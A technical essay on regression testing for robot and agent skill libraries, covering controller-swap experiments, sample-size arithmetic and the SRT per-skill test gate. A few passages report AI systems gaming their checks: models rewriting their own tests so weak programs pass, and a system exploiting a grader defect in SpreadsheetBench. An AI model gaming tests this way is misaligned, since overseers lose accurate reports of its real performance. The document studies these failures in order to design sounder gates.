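Li and colleagues describe DynaHarness, a system that revises the code around a robot agent. One revision extended an existing routine for putting objects into a microwave to every fixture in the kitchen, instead of adding a separate skill. The revision passed a direct comparison with the old version, but in the next full evaluation, five groups of tests that involved placing an object on a stove had 79 fewer successes in total. Reverting the revision restored those successes. If the wider routine had been a separate skill that only new programs called,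 the old stove programs would have kept working.

An append-only library still carries some risk of regression, because new entries can change which skills an agent finds and how it uses them. Lu and colleagues tested ASPIRE on long tasks it had not practised, using libraries of different sizes. Average success rose from about 5% with an empty library to about 31% with lessons from 90 tasks. But on one task, turning on a stove and placing a moka pot, success fell from 68% with lessons from 50 tasks to 26% with lessons from 90. ASPIRE writes only one program per task here, so part of the drop could be due to chance. If the added lessons did cause the drop, ASPIRE got worse at this task without any change to its existing skills.

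Unchanged code can also stop working because its surroundings change. Li and colleagues cite SEAR, a study in which frozen robot programs succeeded in 94.4% of tests under familiar conditions but in only 9% after the camera moved. The programs depended on a particular camera position but did not check it.

A fault in a function that other skills call takes a lot of work to fix in an append-only library. Suppose `grasp` squeezes too hard. The agent can add a gentler `grasp_2`, but `place_in_bin` and `stack` still call the old function. For every task to use the gentler grasp, the agent must also write new versions of both callers and of anything that calls them. The faulty originals stay in the library, where a later search may find them.

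Duplicates can accumulate even without repairs. The RATs snapshot has two skills, `push_surface_inward` and `push_object_closed`, that both push a drawer shut. Extra skills get in the way only when the agent doesn't reliably find the right one. For LYRA, a system that builds its library from human corrections, Li and colleagues report 93% success when the prompt contained retrieved skills and examples and 66% when it contained randomly chosen ones.

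A direct comparison comes from *RoboBridge* (2026), whose skills are written procedures with version numbers. Li and colleagues give the success rates for the full system and two reduced versions on two sets of manipulation tasks:

| Version of RoboBridge | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 83% | 94% |
| Revises skills without validating them | 69% | 63% |
| Only adds skills, never revises them | 44% | 57% |

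On both sets, never revising a skill hurt performance more than revising without a test, though on the second set the gap is small. This is fairly strong evidence that a learning agent needs to be able to correct its old skills, but weaker evidence that overwriting them is safe. RoboBridge's skills are instructions that an agent interprets for each task, and the paper's printed sample calls no other skill by name. A bad overwrite could do more damage in a library of functions that call each other.

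The full version of RoboBridge takes a middle course. It keeps the current skill available as a fallback while it tests a candidate, and makes the replacement only if the candidate passes validity checks and does better on the chosen performance measure. It keeps rejected candidates as audit records, so a reviewer can see what the agent tried and why it isn't in the library. This testing protects the skill being edited, but it protects other skills that rely on that skill only if the test tasks use them. The same is true of the Governor in Skill2Real.

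A gate can also count losses separately, so that gains elsewhere don't cancel them out. Recursia, another system in the survey by Li and colleagues, limits how many earlier successes a revision may lose on any one task. It rejected a revision of its shared robot code that raised the number of completed trials from 7 to 11 out of 50, because one task lost two successes and the limit was one. A gate based only on the total would have accepted the revision, even if it had made the robot worse at that task. With so few trials, though, the two losses may have been bad luck, and the rule may have blocked a real improvement.

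## Replacing one learned step in a robot's task

Rerunning every task after every edit to a skill soon becomes impractical, so an admission gate must choose which tasks to rerun. Programmers call this regression test selection, and for ordinary code they do it by tracing which tests run the changed part. Tracing doesn't work for some robot skills, because one skill can disrupt another without sharing any code with it.

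In *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (April 2026), Qin, Luan and colleagues built robot tasks from a chain of four controllers (reach, grasp, lift and place), replaced one controller at a time, and measured how often the whole chain still succeeded. The controllers are neural networks trained in simulation, not agent-written text. The study is still relevant to agents' skill libraries because the replaced controller affects the others only through the state it leaves the robot in, much as one skill can affect another through a shared file.

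### How programmers choose which tests to rerun

Regression testing can account for up to half the cost of maintaining a program, according to estimates cited by Rothermel and Harrold in *A Safe, Efficient Regression Test Selection Technique* (1997). They compare methods, dating back to 1977, for rerunning only some of the tests. They call a method safe if it selects every test in the existing suite that could reveal a fault in the changed program. A safe method can still miss faults that no existing test would reveal. For example, if every test of `stack` puts the block close to the room's fixed point, a safe method will select all of them after the edit to `grasp`, and they may all pass.

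Their own method first runs each test on the old program and records the path it takes through the code. After an edit, an algorithm steps through the old and new versions side by side. Wherever the two first differ, it selects the tests that reached that point. On seven small C programs, it selected 56% of the tests on average. Some of those tests could not have revealed a fault, but no method can avoid this entirely because identifying exactly which tests would reveal a fault is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can do it in every case.

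The guarantee also depends on a condition that Rothermel and Harrold call controlled regression testing. Apart from the code, everything that could affect a test's result must be the same as when the test last ran. Tests of an agent's library often don't meet this condition, for example when the provider has updated the language model since the last run.

Later tools track whole files, which is less precise but quicker. Ekstazi, a 2015 tool for Java, records which files each test uses and stores a checksum for each file. Next time, it reruns only the tests that used a file whose checksum has changed. Vasic, Parvez and colleagues adapted it to Microsoft's .NET platform in *File-Level vs. Module-Level Regression Test Selection for .NET* (2017), and cut testing time by 44% on average for open-source projects and by 65% for a Microsoft project. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) considered whether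 an edit changes what the code does, and selected 42% fewer tests than Ekstazi with no loss in safety. *Names Are All You Need* (2026) presents a safe method for Python, the language of many code skills.

A file-level tool would handle the edit to `grasp` well, because any test of `stack` also runs `grasp` and would be rerun. The tool is much less useful for a retrained controller, because the program code stays the same and only the network's weights (the numbers it learned in training) change. Qin and colleagues tried an Ekstazi-style selector on their controllers. When it tracked the source code, it found no changes and selected no tests. Tracking the weight files made it select every test after every update, because retraining always changes those files.

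### Sixteen controllers and one that matters

In the main task, two simulated robot arms have to fit a peg into a hole. Qin and colleagues trained each of the four controllers four times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. This gave them four complete sets of controllers, which I will call A, B, C and D. They stand in for the versions a robot's owner would get by retraining.

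For each test, they took the chain from one set, replaced one controller with its counterpart from another set, and ran the old and new chains 100 times each. Both chains used the same 100 seeds for the starting positions, so that neither would get easier starts. They also ran each controller alone on the whole task to get its solo score.

The table shows success rates in percent for the reach controllers, alone and in each chain.

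| | Reach from A | Reach from B | Reach from C | Reach from D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach controller alone | 5 | 3 | 27 | 88 |
| With the other controllers from A | 16 | 13 | 28 | 68 |
| With the other controllers from B | 29 | 19 | 48 | 74 |
| With the other controllers from C | 8 | 0 | 31 | 77 |
| With the other controllers from D | 17 | 12 | 40 | 71 |

D's reach controller succeeds in 88.0% of runs when tested alone, and none of the other 15 controllers exceeds 32.0%. A chain's success depends mostly on which reach controller it has. Putting D's into B's chain raises success from 19% to 74%, while putting B's into D's chain lowers it from 71% to 12%. Gains and losses nearly cancel across all the swaps, so the average change is close to zero despite these large effects.

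Qin and colleagues also mixed whole sets, testing all 16 chains that take each controller from either A or D. The eight chains with D's reach controller averaged 70.5%, and the eight with A's averaged 18.1%, a difference of 52 points. When they mixed A and B, which both have weak reach controllers, the difference was less than 3 points.

Some other difference between the sets might explain these results. To check, the researchers blended the weights of D's reach controller with those of each of the others, in steps of a tenth. Many blends near the middle failed completely when run alone, and the chains that used them failed too. Over 33 blends, the correlation between solo score and chain success was 0.94. This is good evidence that the solo score tracks something that affects whether the chain succeeds.

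A second task, opening a door, gave a similar but weaker result from 30 runs per chain. On its own, A's grasp controller succeeded in 73.3% of runs, and the other three succeeded in at most 3.3%. Putting A's grasp controller into B's chain raised the chain's success rate from 0% to 83.3%, while the controllers from C and D left it at 0%. The chains from A and C opened the door at least 90% of the time with any grasp controller, and D's showed no clear pattern, so only B's chain replicated the first task's result.

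The door task also shows a limit of solo scores. C's place controller succeeded in 80% of runs on its own, but B's chain still failed every time it used that controller. The earlier controllers had presumably left the robot in a state it couldn't recover from.

Comparing how the controllers move would take less work than running whole tasks, but it did not identify D's reach controller as the important one. Qin and colleagues measured how much each reach controller's actions differed from those of the other three. D's ranked third of the four, and B's, which succeeds alone in only 3% of runs, differed most. Smoothness of movement, path length and the range of end states didn't single out D's either. Such measures can detect that a retrained controller behaves differently, but not whether it has got better or worse.

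### Why a "reach" controller can insert a peg

Surprisingly, a controller for reaching can complete a peg insertion by itself. The same team gives a likely explanation in a companion paper, *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026). The team read its own code and found that all four controllers for this task had trained on the whole task, so "reach" and "grasp" were only labels. The system switched to the next controller every 62 steps, whatever the robot had achieved. The swap study uses the same task, training seeds, 62-step limit and simulation framework, so its controllers were very probably trained and switched in the same way.

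If so, the solo score predicts chain success partly because each controller was attempting the whole task. A reviewer would learn less from a solo test of a specialised skill. `grasp` can't stack a block by itself, so its solo test covers only the grip, and the faulty edit passed that test.

The clock also caused failures. It often took control away from a controller that had already inserted the peg, and the next controller then lost the position. When Qin and colleagues let whichever controller reached the goal keep control until the end, average success rose from 3.3% to 26.7% with no retraining. Changing the rule for handing over control can therefore alter a chain's behaviour even when every skill stays the same.

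### Testing one controller before the whole chain

Qin and colleagues turned the solo score into a method for deciding which updates need a full test. Their selector works as follows:

1. Compare the solo scores of the old and new controllers.
2. If they differ by at least 10 points, accept the new controller if its score is higher and reject it if it is lower.
3. If they differ by less, run the whole chain and accept the new controller unless success falls by more than 5 points.

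They tried this on all 48 possible replacements of one controller in the peg task. For the reference label, they counted an update as good only if the chain's measured success went up. The table's last column, derived from the published success rates, shows how many harmful updates each method accepted, meaning updates that lowered measured success by more than 5 points.

| Method | Agreement with the reference label | Updates that needed a chain test | Harmful updates accepted |
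|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every update | 50.0% | 0 | 12 |
| Solo scores only | 75.0% | 0 | 3 |
| Selector | 81.25% | 24 | 0 |
| Full retesting | 75.0% | 48 | 0 |

Full retesting scores below 100% because it accepts drops of up to 5 points, since small differences are often due to chance, while the reference label counts any drop or tie as a regression. All of the disagreement comes from the 12 of 48 updates that tied or dropped by no more than 5 points. In an earlier version with 30 runs per chain, full retesting agreed with the label 87.5% of the time. With so few runs, scores move in steps of 3.3 points, and fewer updates fall within that range.

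The selector's lead over full retesting comes from three updates, which lowered the chain's success by 2, 3 and 4 points. A hundred runs can't reliably detect differences that small, so the lead is weak evidence that the selector makes better decisions. The stronger result is that the selector rejected every harmful update that full retesting rejected, using half as many chain tests.

Relying on solo scores alone meant accepting three new lift controllers that cut the success of B's chain from 37% to between 8% and 22%. All the lift controllers had solo scores of 6% or less, so the solo test could barely distinguish them. The selector sends such close cases to a chain test. Running the same number of chain tests on randomly chosen updates gave 75.1% agreement on average, and matched the selector in only 3.9% of simulations.

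The "half the cost" figure also leaves out the solo tests. Solo tests of 16 controllers take 1,600 runs and 24 chain tests take another 2,400, for a total of 4,000, compared with 4,800 for full retesting. The saving grows when many chains use the same controller, because one solo test serves them all. For a controller that only one chain uses, the selector could easily take more runs than testing the chain directly.

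### How many runs a gate needs

Suppose an old version of a skill succeeds 90% of the time and a new one 80%. To tell them apart, a reviewer has to decide how often a false alarm is acceptable and how often the test should catch a real drop. The usual choices are 5% significance, which means a false alarm in one case out of twenty when the versions are equally good, and 80% power, which means catching a drop of this size four times out of five. The number of independent runs for each version is then about

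n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance and power. For 90% and 80%, this gives 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196 runs. A slightly different formula, which reproduces the 356 runs that *Physical AI* (2026) gives for telling 60% from 70%, gives 199. Either way, the reviewer needs about 200 runs of each version, or 400 in total.

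Robot researchers usually do far fewer runs, typically 10 to 20 according to *PhAIL* (2026). *Physical AI* notes that even 20 successes in 20 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 83%. *RoboLab* (2026), a benchmark with 10 runs per task, gives a margin of error of about 19 points for a success rate near 90% and recommends at least 100 runs to detect differences under 10 points.

Admission gates use similarly few runs. Skill2Real's Governor uses 25, and a gate in the companion paper by Qin and colleagues uses 30 for each version. With either number per version, the significance test above would detect a drop in success from 90% to 80% less than one time in five. With 30, success would have to fall from 90% to about 60% for the test to detect the drop four times out of five.

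A gate can catch more regressions by rejecting every version that scores lower than the old one, even when the difference isn't statistically significant. With 30 runs each, this rule would catch the drop from 90% to 80% about four times out of five, but it would also reject about 40% of new versions that were as good as the old ones.

The gate in the companion paper shows a similar trade-off. It rejects a new version if its average reward, which includes credit for partial progress, is more than 10% lower than the old version's. It rejected all 12 versions that the researchers had deliberately damaged, but they had chosen damage well above that threshold. It also rejected 22.5% of the undamaged versions, though some of these may really have been worse, since ordinary training can also cause regressions.

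Stopping a test as soon as the evidence is clear can save runs. *Physical AI* reports savings of up to 32% for one such method. Stopping early helps most when the difference is large. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) finds that when only a few runs are allowed, the power to detect gaps under 20 points is generally low.

Paired seeds can reduce the number of trials further. The reviewer runs both versions from the same starting states and looks only at the pairs where one succeeds and the other fails. If the old version succeeds and the new one fails in 10% of all starting states, and the reverse never happens, 77 pairs are enough to tell a 90% success rate from 80%. If the two results in a pair are unrelated, the reviewer needs about 202 pairs, so pairing doesn't help. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) gives 57 pairs for a gap of 20 points. Small gaps require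 many more pairs, and *PhAIL* estimates 600 to 1,500 for a gap of 5 points, the tolerance that Qin and colleagues used.

Pairing seems to have helped little in the swap study. Its tables list four scores for each original chain, one for each controller that the researchers replaced. If the seeds had fixed everything random, the four scores would be identical. For B's chain they are 19%, 36%, 37% and 28%, and across all four chains the scores vary about as much as independent runs would. In the companion paper's runs, the seeds never reached the part of the simulator that places the objects, which may explain the variation.

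This also makes the three harmful lift updates look less severe. The 37% they started from was the highest of B's four scores. Measured from the average of 30%, the drops are 8 to 22 points instead of 15 to 29. A reviewer can check for this problem by running an unchanged chain twice with the same seeds. If the results differ, the seeds don't control everything, and the reviewer should plan for closer to 200 runs than 77.

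## A regression suite kept with every skill

Self-Regression-Test (SRT), a system built by Yi and colleagues, uses a small regression suite for each skill. It makes the suite from the skill's own past runs and reruns the same tests on later edits, instead of running a new batch of whole-task trials for every update. SRT only decides whether to admit changes, which another program proposes.

### How past runs become tests

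SRT saves up to 64 runs for each skill, both successes and failures. A saved run includes the task, every tool call, the final answer, a verdict on that answer and the version of the skill that the agent used. A language model, the synthesizer, reads these runs and writes eight tests. Each test consists of a reworded past task, a condition that the new run must meet, and a label that marks the test as critical or as a warning. There are three kinds of condition:

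- An *outcome check* compares the final answer with an earlier correct one.
- A *trace check* requires a certain step, such as cleaning up the input before calling a tool.
- A *negative check* forbids something that went wrong in a failed run, such as giving an answer without evidence.

Yi and colleagues use an invented example to show why the steps matter. A skill searches for passages, removes duplicates and ranks the rest by how well they fit the question. An edit adds a better ranking method but drops the call that removes duplicates. When a search happens to return no duplicates, the final answer doesn't change, so the outcome checks pass. But a trace check fails because it requires the agent to remove duplicates before ranking. SRT sends this failure back to the editing program, which restores the missing step and keeps the new ranking method.

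Ordinary code decides whether a run meets a condition where possible, and five language-model judges vote when correct answers can differ in wording. Versions that SRT admitted passed 90.3% of checks on reworded tasks it had never used, compared with 71.0% for versions admitted by a gate that required exact copies of stored answers. Requiring exact answers within SRT itself raised the share of rejected proposals from 14% to 33%.

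### Commit, repair or reject

For each proposed edit, SRT does the following:

1. It runs the new version on each of the eight test inputs.
2. If the new version passes every test, SRT commits it to the library.
3. If more than half of the eight tests are critical ones that the new version failed, SRT rejects it and keeps the old version.
4. Otherwise, SRT returns the failed tests to the editing program, which gets up to three attempts at a repair. Each repaired version faces the same eight tests.
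5. If any test still fails after the third repair, SRT rejects the edit.

The threshold of one half is lenient, because a version that fails four of its eight critical tests can still be repaired. A version must pass every test to enter the library, but each repair gives a bad version another chance to pass by luck. Suppose an edit makes a skill fail each test one time in five. It would pass all eight about 17% of the time (0.8⁸). If three repairs leave that failure rate unchanged, at least one of the four attempts would pass about half the time. This may partly explain why raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 increased erosion from 5.8 to 9.1 points.

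Other kinds of change have their own rules. For each kind, the table gives the rule and the share of proposals that received each first decision from SRT.

| Proposed change | What has to pass | Committed | Sent to repair | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | The skill's own suite | 69% | 21% | 10% |
| Merge of two skills | The suites of both skills | 61% | 24% | 15% |
| Deletion | The deleted skill's suite, run with the remaining library | 66% | 14% | 20% |
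| New skill | Nothing | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The rule for deletions is good because it checks whether the rest of the library can still do the deleted skill's work. The rule for new skills is the weakest. A new skill has no past runs, so it gets its tests only when SRT next refreshes its suites, which happens every 50 rounds. Until then, it can draw requests away from an existing skill, and SRT doesn't rerun that skill's suite to check for this.

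SRT also doesn't rerun the suites of skills that depend on an edited one. After the edit to `grasp`, it would catch the fault in `stack` only if the suite for `grasp` included a stacking task that checks where the block lands. SRT builds a skill's suite from runs in which the agent retrieved that skill, so the suite could include such a task if the agent sometimes retrieves `grasp` directly while stacking. If `stack` calls `grasp` from its code, the run probably doesn't count as a use of `grasp`, and the tests may cover only the grip. Simultaneous edits to several skills are even harder to test, and Yi and colleagues found that separate suites miss some of the damage.

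### What the suites preserved

Yi and colleagues tested SRT with four programs that propose changes and on three benchmarks. Lifelong AgentBench is a long stream of agent tasks, SealQA has search questions, and OfficeQA Pro has questions about office documents. They built each starting library from old tasks and let it change over 600 or 1,000 rounds of new ones. They measured what the library retained with 400 or 500 old tasks they had set aside.

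In all twelve combinations, SRT raised accuracy on the old tasks by 8.3 to 11.4 points. Accuracy on new tasks fell by 0.8 to 1.5 points. The versions with and without SRT received the same proposals, so the difference comes from the gate. In normal use, a rejected edit would also affect what the agent proposes next, which this design leaves out.

The next table shows one combination in more detail, Lifelong AgentBench with an editing program called SkillRL. "Replay" means practising old tasks. CPE is Yu and colleagues' penalty on change. In the one-time review, a model judges each edit using the old skill, the new skill and eight past runs, but no stored tests.

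| Method | Erosion (points) | Accuracy on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 18.7 | 62.4% |
| Replay | 13.1 | 58.5% |
| CPE, weaker setting | 11.2 | 56.6% |
| CPE, stronger setting | 7.9 | 49.1% |
| One-time review | 10.2 | 59.3% |
| SRT without repair | 7.6 | 57.7% |
| SRT | 7.3 | 60.9% |

Unlike CPE, SRT can accept a large edit if it passes the tests. Most of SRT's protection comes from the tests. The repairs mainly recover useful edits that the tests would otherwise block, which adds about three points on new tasks.

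Stored tests seem to help mainly because they take less time than freshly written ones, so more of them can be used. Yi and colleagues instead credit their advantage to keeping the same tests from one version to the next. But writing eight new tests for every edit gave almost the same result as SRT, with 7.1 points of erosion and 60.8% on new tasks. It was slower, adding 23.1% to the running time where SRT added 14.0%. When the added time was held to SRT's level, only four new tests could be written per edit, and erosion rose to 8.9 points. SRT does no better when it has only four tests. The sum of its accuracy on old and new tasks then falls from 119.9 to 116.0, slightly below the 117.8 for four fresh tests.

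### How often the gate is wrong

To measure the gate's errors, Yi and colleagues constructed 600 edits and judged them with a separate check. Half were harmful because they narrowed a skill's trigger too far, swapped a tool for one that behaves differently, or dropped a step the skill needed. SRT let through 11% of the harmful edits and rejected 8% of the others. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of rejected edits that were harmful with the share of harmful edits that were rejected, was 0.90. With outcome checks alone, SRT missed 20% of the harmful edits, so adding checks on steps and past failures nearly halved the misses.

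SRT did worse on natural edits, with an F1 of 0.85 on 150 edits that the editing programs had actually proposed. This score and the other published figures imply that SRT missed about one harmful edit in seven.

With only eight tests, the suite has obvious gaps. One harmful edit narrowed a skill's trigger to a single customer, and SRT accepted it because no test involved another customer. SRT was also poor at catching kinds of fault that its test writer had not seen. It missed 34% of edits that left unwanted data behind for a later call and 47% of those that led to an irreversible action, such as sending something before checking it. Each test starts from a clean state, so it can't show what carries over from one call to the next.

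Yi and colleagues also replayed the 204 changes that people had merged into a public skill repository over a year. They counted 23 as harmful, meaning that someone later had to repair the same skill because the change had broken old behaviour.

| SRT's decision | Changes | Later needed a repair |
|---|---|---|
| Commit | 171 | 12 (7%) |
| Commit after repair | 17 | 4 (24%) |
| Reject | 16 | 7 (44%) |

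A rejected change was about six times as likely to need a later repair as one that SRT would have committed at once, so a rejection was a useful warning. But SRT would have committed more than half of the harmful changes without flagging them. The nine rejected changes that had no later repair may have been false alarms, or they may have done damage that nobody repaired. These results come from one repository, so the exact rates may not carry over to others.

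### What the coverage bound promises

Yi and colleagues derive a limit on how much an accepted edit can cost. Take the n old tasks that depend on the edited skill, and give each a score between 0 and 1. For each task t, let dₜ be its score before the edit minus its score afterwards. Suppose that for some tasks, the covered ones, a pass on the suite guarantees that the score doesn't fall. For these tasks, dₜ is at most 0. For the others it is at most 1, because no task can lose more than its whole score. The average loss is then

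erosion = (1/n) Σ dₜ ≤ (number of uncovered tasks) / n = 1 − Cov

where Cov is the covered share of the old tasks. With 86% coverage, SRT's figure at the default settings, one edit could cost at most 14 points.

The algebra is correct, but it relies on the strong assumption that passing a test guarantees success on every task the test covers. In the experiments, Yi and colleagues counted an old task as covered if it belonged to the same group of behaviours as one of the test inputs. Covered tasks still accounted for 58% of the erosion, so a pass on one task in a group doesn't guarantee success on the rest.

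A covered task lost score after 4.0% of accepted edits, and an uncovered one after 18%. Covered tasks were so much more common that their small losses added up to more than half of the total:

(0.86 × 4.0) / (0.86 × 4.0 + 0.14 × 18) ≈ 0.58

So a related test makes a loss about four and a half times less likely, but the expected loss can still exceed 14 points. A second version of the bound allows for errors by adding ε · Cov, where ε is the chance that a covered task loses score despite a pass. With the measured ε of 4.0%, the limit on the expected loss rises to about 17 points. This limit is more realistic, but it depends on an error rate that someone has to keep measuring.

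The bound also covers only one edit. It would extend to a series of edits to the same skill if the suite never changed, because a covered task would never lose anything and an uncovered task could lose its whole score only once. The total loss would still be at most 1 − Cov.

This argument no longer holds when the tests are refreshed, because only tasks covered at every edit stay protected. A task can lose its whole score during a single 50-round period without coverage. In the main experiment, suites that never changed covered 71% of the old tasks. With refreshes, 78% of the behaviour groups that had a test at the start still had one at the end. If the groups are similar in size, at most about 55% of the old tasks (0.71 × 0.78) stayed covered throughout. The limit on total erosion then rises from 29 points to at least 45.

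Erosion was 10.6 points with fixed suites and 7.3 with a refresh every 50 rounds, probably because the new tests fit the agent's current use of the skills better. But refreshing also weakens the guarantee. Keeping the critical tests through each refresh looks like a good compromise. It raised the share of groups that still had a test at the end from 78% to 91%, lowered erosion slightly, to 7.1 points, and added very little running time.

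A refresh can also make an unnoticed regression permanent. SRT writes the new tests from runs of the current version and discards any test that this version fails. If the gate has admitted an edit that drops a needed step, the current version fails any new test that requires the step, so SRT discards that test. Yi and colleagues argue that a refresh can't turn an unnoticed regression into the new standard, but this holds only if the gate has never admitted one.

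### Who may change the tests

SRT freezes a suite while it judges a proposal, so the editing program can't get a failing edit admitted by changing the tests. Yi and colleagues measured the effect of this on versions admitted to the library after a repair. With a frozen suite, 9% of them did worse on held-out old tasks. The figure was 13% when the synthesizer wrote new tests from past runs at each attempt, and 24% when it could also see the new version as it wrote them, presumably because it treated some of the new version's faults as intended behaviour.

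In a comparison of five models, each one did worst as an agent when it had also written the tests. A model probably overlooks many of the same problems in both roles.

Control of the tests matters even more when an agent can rewrite them freely. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had seven models write programs to play five Atari games. Over ten rounds, each model could edit both its program and the tests that scored it. All 35 final programs, one for each model and game, scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the model's own tests, but 15 of them played worse than random moves.

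The researchers then added a hidden check that compared each new program with the old one and revealed only whether it accepted the new one. The check raised the final Breakout score for all six models tested. Some of the gain came from being able to keep the old program. When every method had the same number of proposals, the average Breakout score was 7.7 with no gate, 13.9 with a gate that used the agent's own tests, and 15.4 with the hidden check.

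Even an outside test needs checking. An earlier version of the system in *EvoSkill v2* (2026) found a defect in the grader for SpreadsheetBench v2 and wrote a skill to exploit it, with instructions to repair the text of formulas and never recalculate them. In the new version, the user supplies the grader, and the part of the system that writes skills never sees the test tasks or their scores.

*Skill-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026) lets the system revise its own tests. Each skill comes with a list of checks on what the agent does and observes. The checks may be too loose if a run passes them but fails the task, or too strict if a run fails them but completes the task. In either case, a language model proposes a revision. For example, one set of checks passed a run in which the agent had collected only one of two objects, so the revised version counts the objects.

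Two rules limit these revisions. The model must copy unchanged the statements that define a skill's purpose. The new checks must also predict success and failure on saved runs at least as well as the old checks did, by three measures. The outcomes come from the task itself, so the model can't improve its score by making the checks easier.

With the second rule, the system committed 10 revisions in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and the agent succeeded in 95.3% of the tasks. Without it, the system committed 46 revisions, nine of which made at least one of the measures worse, and the agent succeeded in 75.0%. That gap may overstate the direct damage from bad revisions, because the agent's model was training at the same time and could also have learned from the worse library.

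The new checks only have to be no worse than the old ones, so the system can accept a revision whose checks still make many mistakes. One accepted revision raised the limit for detecting a loop from two identical actions in a row to three, but the revised checks still rejected two thirds of the successful runs used to judge them. More importantly, the replay tests only the checks, not the skill's instructions. A revision can change both, and Ma and colleagues describe no step in which the agent tries the new instructions before the system accepts them. SRT does run the new version, so it gives better evidence about how an edited skill behaves.

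*A Wrong Turn Does Not Ruin the Journey* (Feng, Wang and Sun, 2026) describes SkillPivot, a system that judges skill edits from text alone. SkillPivot finds the point where a failed run went wrong, has a stronger model continue from there, and uses the difference between the two continuations to edit the skill. A reviewer model then compares the old and new text and gives two scores from 0 to 1, one for keeping useful rules and one for adding advice that applies beyond the failed task. SkillPivot accepts the edit if both scores are at least 0.5.

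A comparison like this could catch deleted rules, which caused much of the loss when models rewrote skills without feedback. It can't show how an agent will respond to the new text. Average accuracy on ToolQA, a benchmark of questions that require tools, rose from 53.2% to 59.4% over six rounds of edits. But in the fourth round, accuracy on one group of questions fell from 58.4% to 54.5%, while the average over all six groups barely changed. A test on that group might have caught the drop before the edit was added to the library.

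Feng and colleagues also tried leaving out the review, and in some groups accuracy was slightly higher without it. They argue that the review helps over longer periods by keeping bad edits from accumulating. That's plausible, but the experiment compared edits from single groups, so it doesn't test the long-term benefit.

### Tests that preserve an old mistake

A regression test that preserves past behaviour may preserve a mistake. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis measured this for ordinary code in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026). They took 145 past changes to three Python projects, inserted faults that the projects' own tests missed, and had a model write regression tests from the faulty code. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of these tests enforced the fault, meaning they passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2% to 5%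 revealed the fault by failing on the faulty code and passing on the correct code.

Test generators commonly discard any test that fails on the current code, which removes the tests that would reveal a fault. The published counts imply that 11% to 29% of the remaining tests would enforce a fault. Between 83% and 91% of these still did so at the end of the history that Charoosaei and colleagues followed, and almost all the others dropped out only because someone had rewritten the faulty code.

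SRT writes outcome checks only from runs with approved answers, which gives it some protection. But a wrong answer can be approved, and SRT also discards tests that the current version fails. To measure the possible harm, Yi and colleagues recorded wrong outputs from 60 skills as correct and then proposed the right fix for each. SRT blocked 31% of the fixes. In 9% of cases, its repair loop restored the faulty behaviour.

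They then added a rule that makes SRT drop an outcome check when a new version fails it but gives the known correct answer. This cut the share of blocked fixes to 8% and reversed fixes to 2%, while missed regressions rose only from 11% to 12%. The rule works only where someone has recorded the correct answer, which is common in benchmarks but much less so in everyday work. If the recorded answer is wrong, SRT still blocks corrections to it.

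### What the tests did for human reviewers

Yi and colleagues also asked whether the tests help people judge an edit. Eighteen graduate students in software engineering judged 60 edits each. They saw each edit as a diff, a listing of the changed lines, either alone, with three past runs, or with the SRT tests and their results.

With the diff alone, the students were right 54.8% of the time and took a median of 95 seconds. With the tests, they were right 84.6% of the time and took a median of 61 seconds. The past runs of the skill helped less, raising accuracy to about 67%.

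The published error rates suggest that the students did better than guessing with the diff alone, even though only 54.8% of their judgements were right. They wrongly flagged 25% of the harmless edits and wrongly accepted 18% of the harmful ones, which leaves about a quarter of the judgements neither right nor wrong. Yi and colleagues don't explain the gap, but perhaps the students could say that they were unsure. If so, the tests helped partly by enabling more students to reach a decision.

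The students may also have relied heavily on SRT's results. SRT alone was right about 90% of the time on the full set of constructed edits, so a student who always followed it would probably have beaten the group's average. The study therefore gives good evidence that test results help reviewers, but little that reviewers catch what the tests miss.

An earlier user study, *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), also found that people judged AI-written code more accurately when they saw tests. But some of the proposed tests were wrong, and participants had to decide which ones to trust. If they misjudged a test, the tool filtered the code suggestions by that answer and removed every correct one.

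## Edits to skills that share a helper, a trigger or a tool

SRT gives each skill its own tests, but an agent may change several related skills in the same round. Suppose two purchasing skills share a helper that looks up prices. One edit makes the helper return cents instead of dollars and adjusts the first skill to match. Another edit adds a rule to the second skill that any price above 100 needs a manager's approval. If the gate tests each edit with the rest of the library unchanged, both pass. When both are applied, the second skill requires approval for a two-dollar purchase because the helper returns its price as 200.

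### Two edits in the same round

To measure how much of this damage separate tests miss, Yi and colleagues put together 180 rounds in which two skills with a shared helper both changed. An independent audit then ran the skills to find out which had lost old behaviour. The experiment compared three gates:

- *Separate tests* are SRT's normal rule. Each edit faces only its own skill's suite.
- *Sequential tests* take the two edits in turn. The gate undoes the second edit if it makes the first skill fail its suite.
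- A *joint test* comes after both edits have entered the library. The gate runs a prepared set of inputs that involve the shared helper, and undoes the whole round if old behaviour has got worse.

| Gate | Both skills intact | One broken | Both broken | Added running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tests | 71.2% | 19.9% | 8.9% | 14.0% |
| Sequential tests | 75.4% | 18.7% | 5.9% | 14.7% |
| Joint test | 81.6% | 15.3% | 3.1% | 16.3% |

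The joint test helps, and with 180 rounds a ten-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Even with the test, at least one skill was broken in nearly a fifth of the rounds. Most of the remaining failures between skills involved helpers that neither skill's tests had required.

Sequential testing gives about two fifths of the benefit for very little extra time, and it needs no new tests because both suites already exist. But it protects only whichever skill the gate processes first.

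The joint test can also discard useful edits, because it undoes both edits even if only one is at fault. The table doesn't show this loss, since the restored old versions presumably count as intact. Yi and colleagues report no accuracy on new tasks for this experiment, so it's unclear how many useful edits the test discarded.

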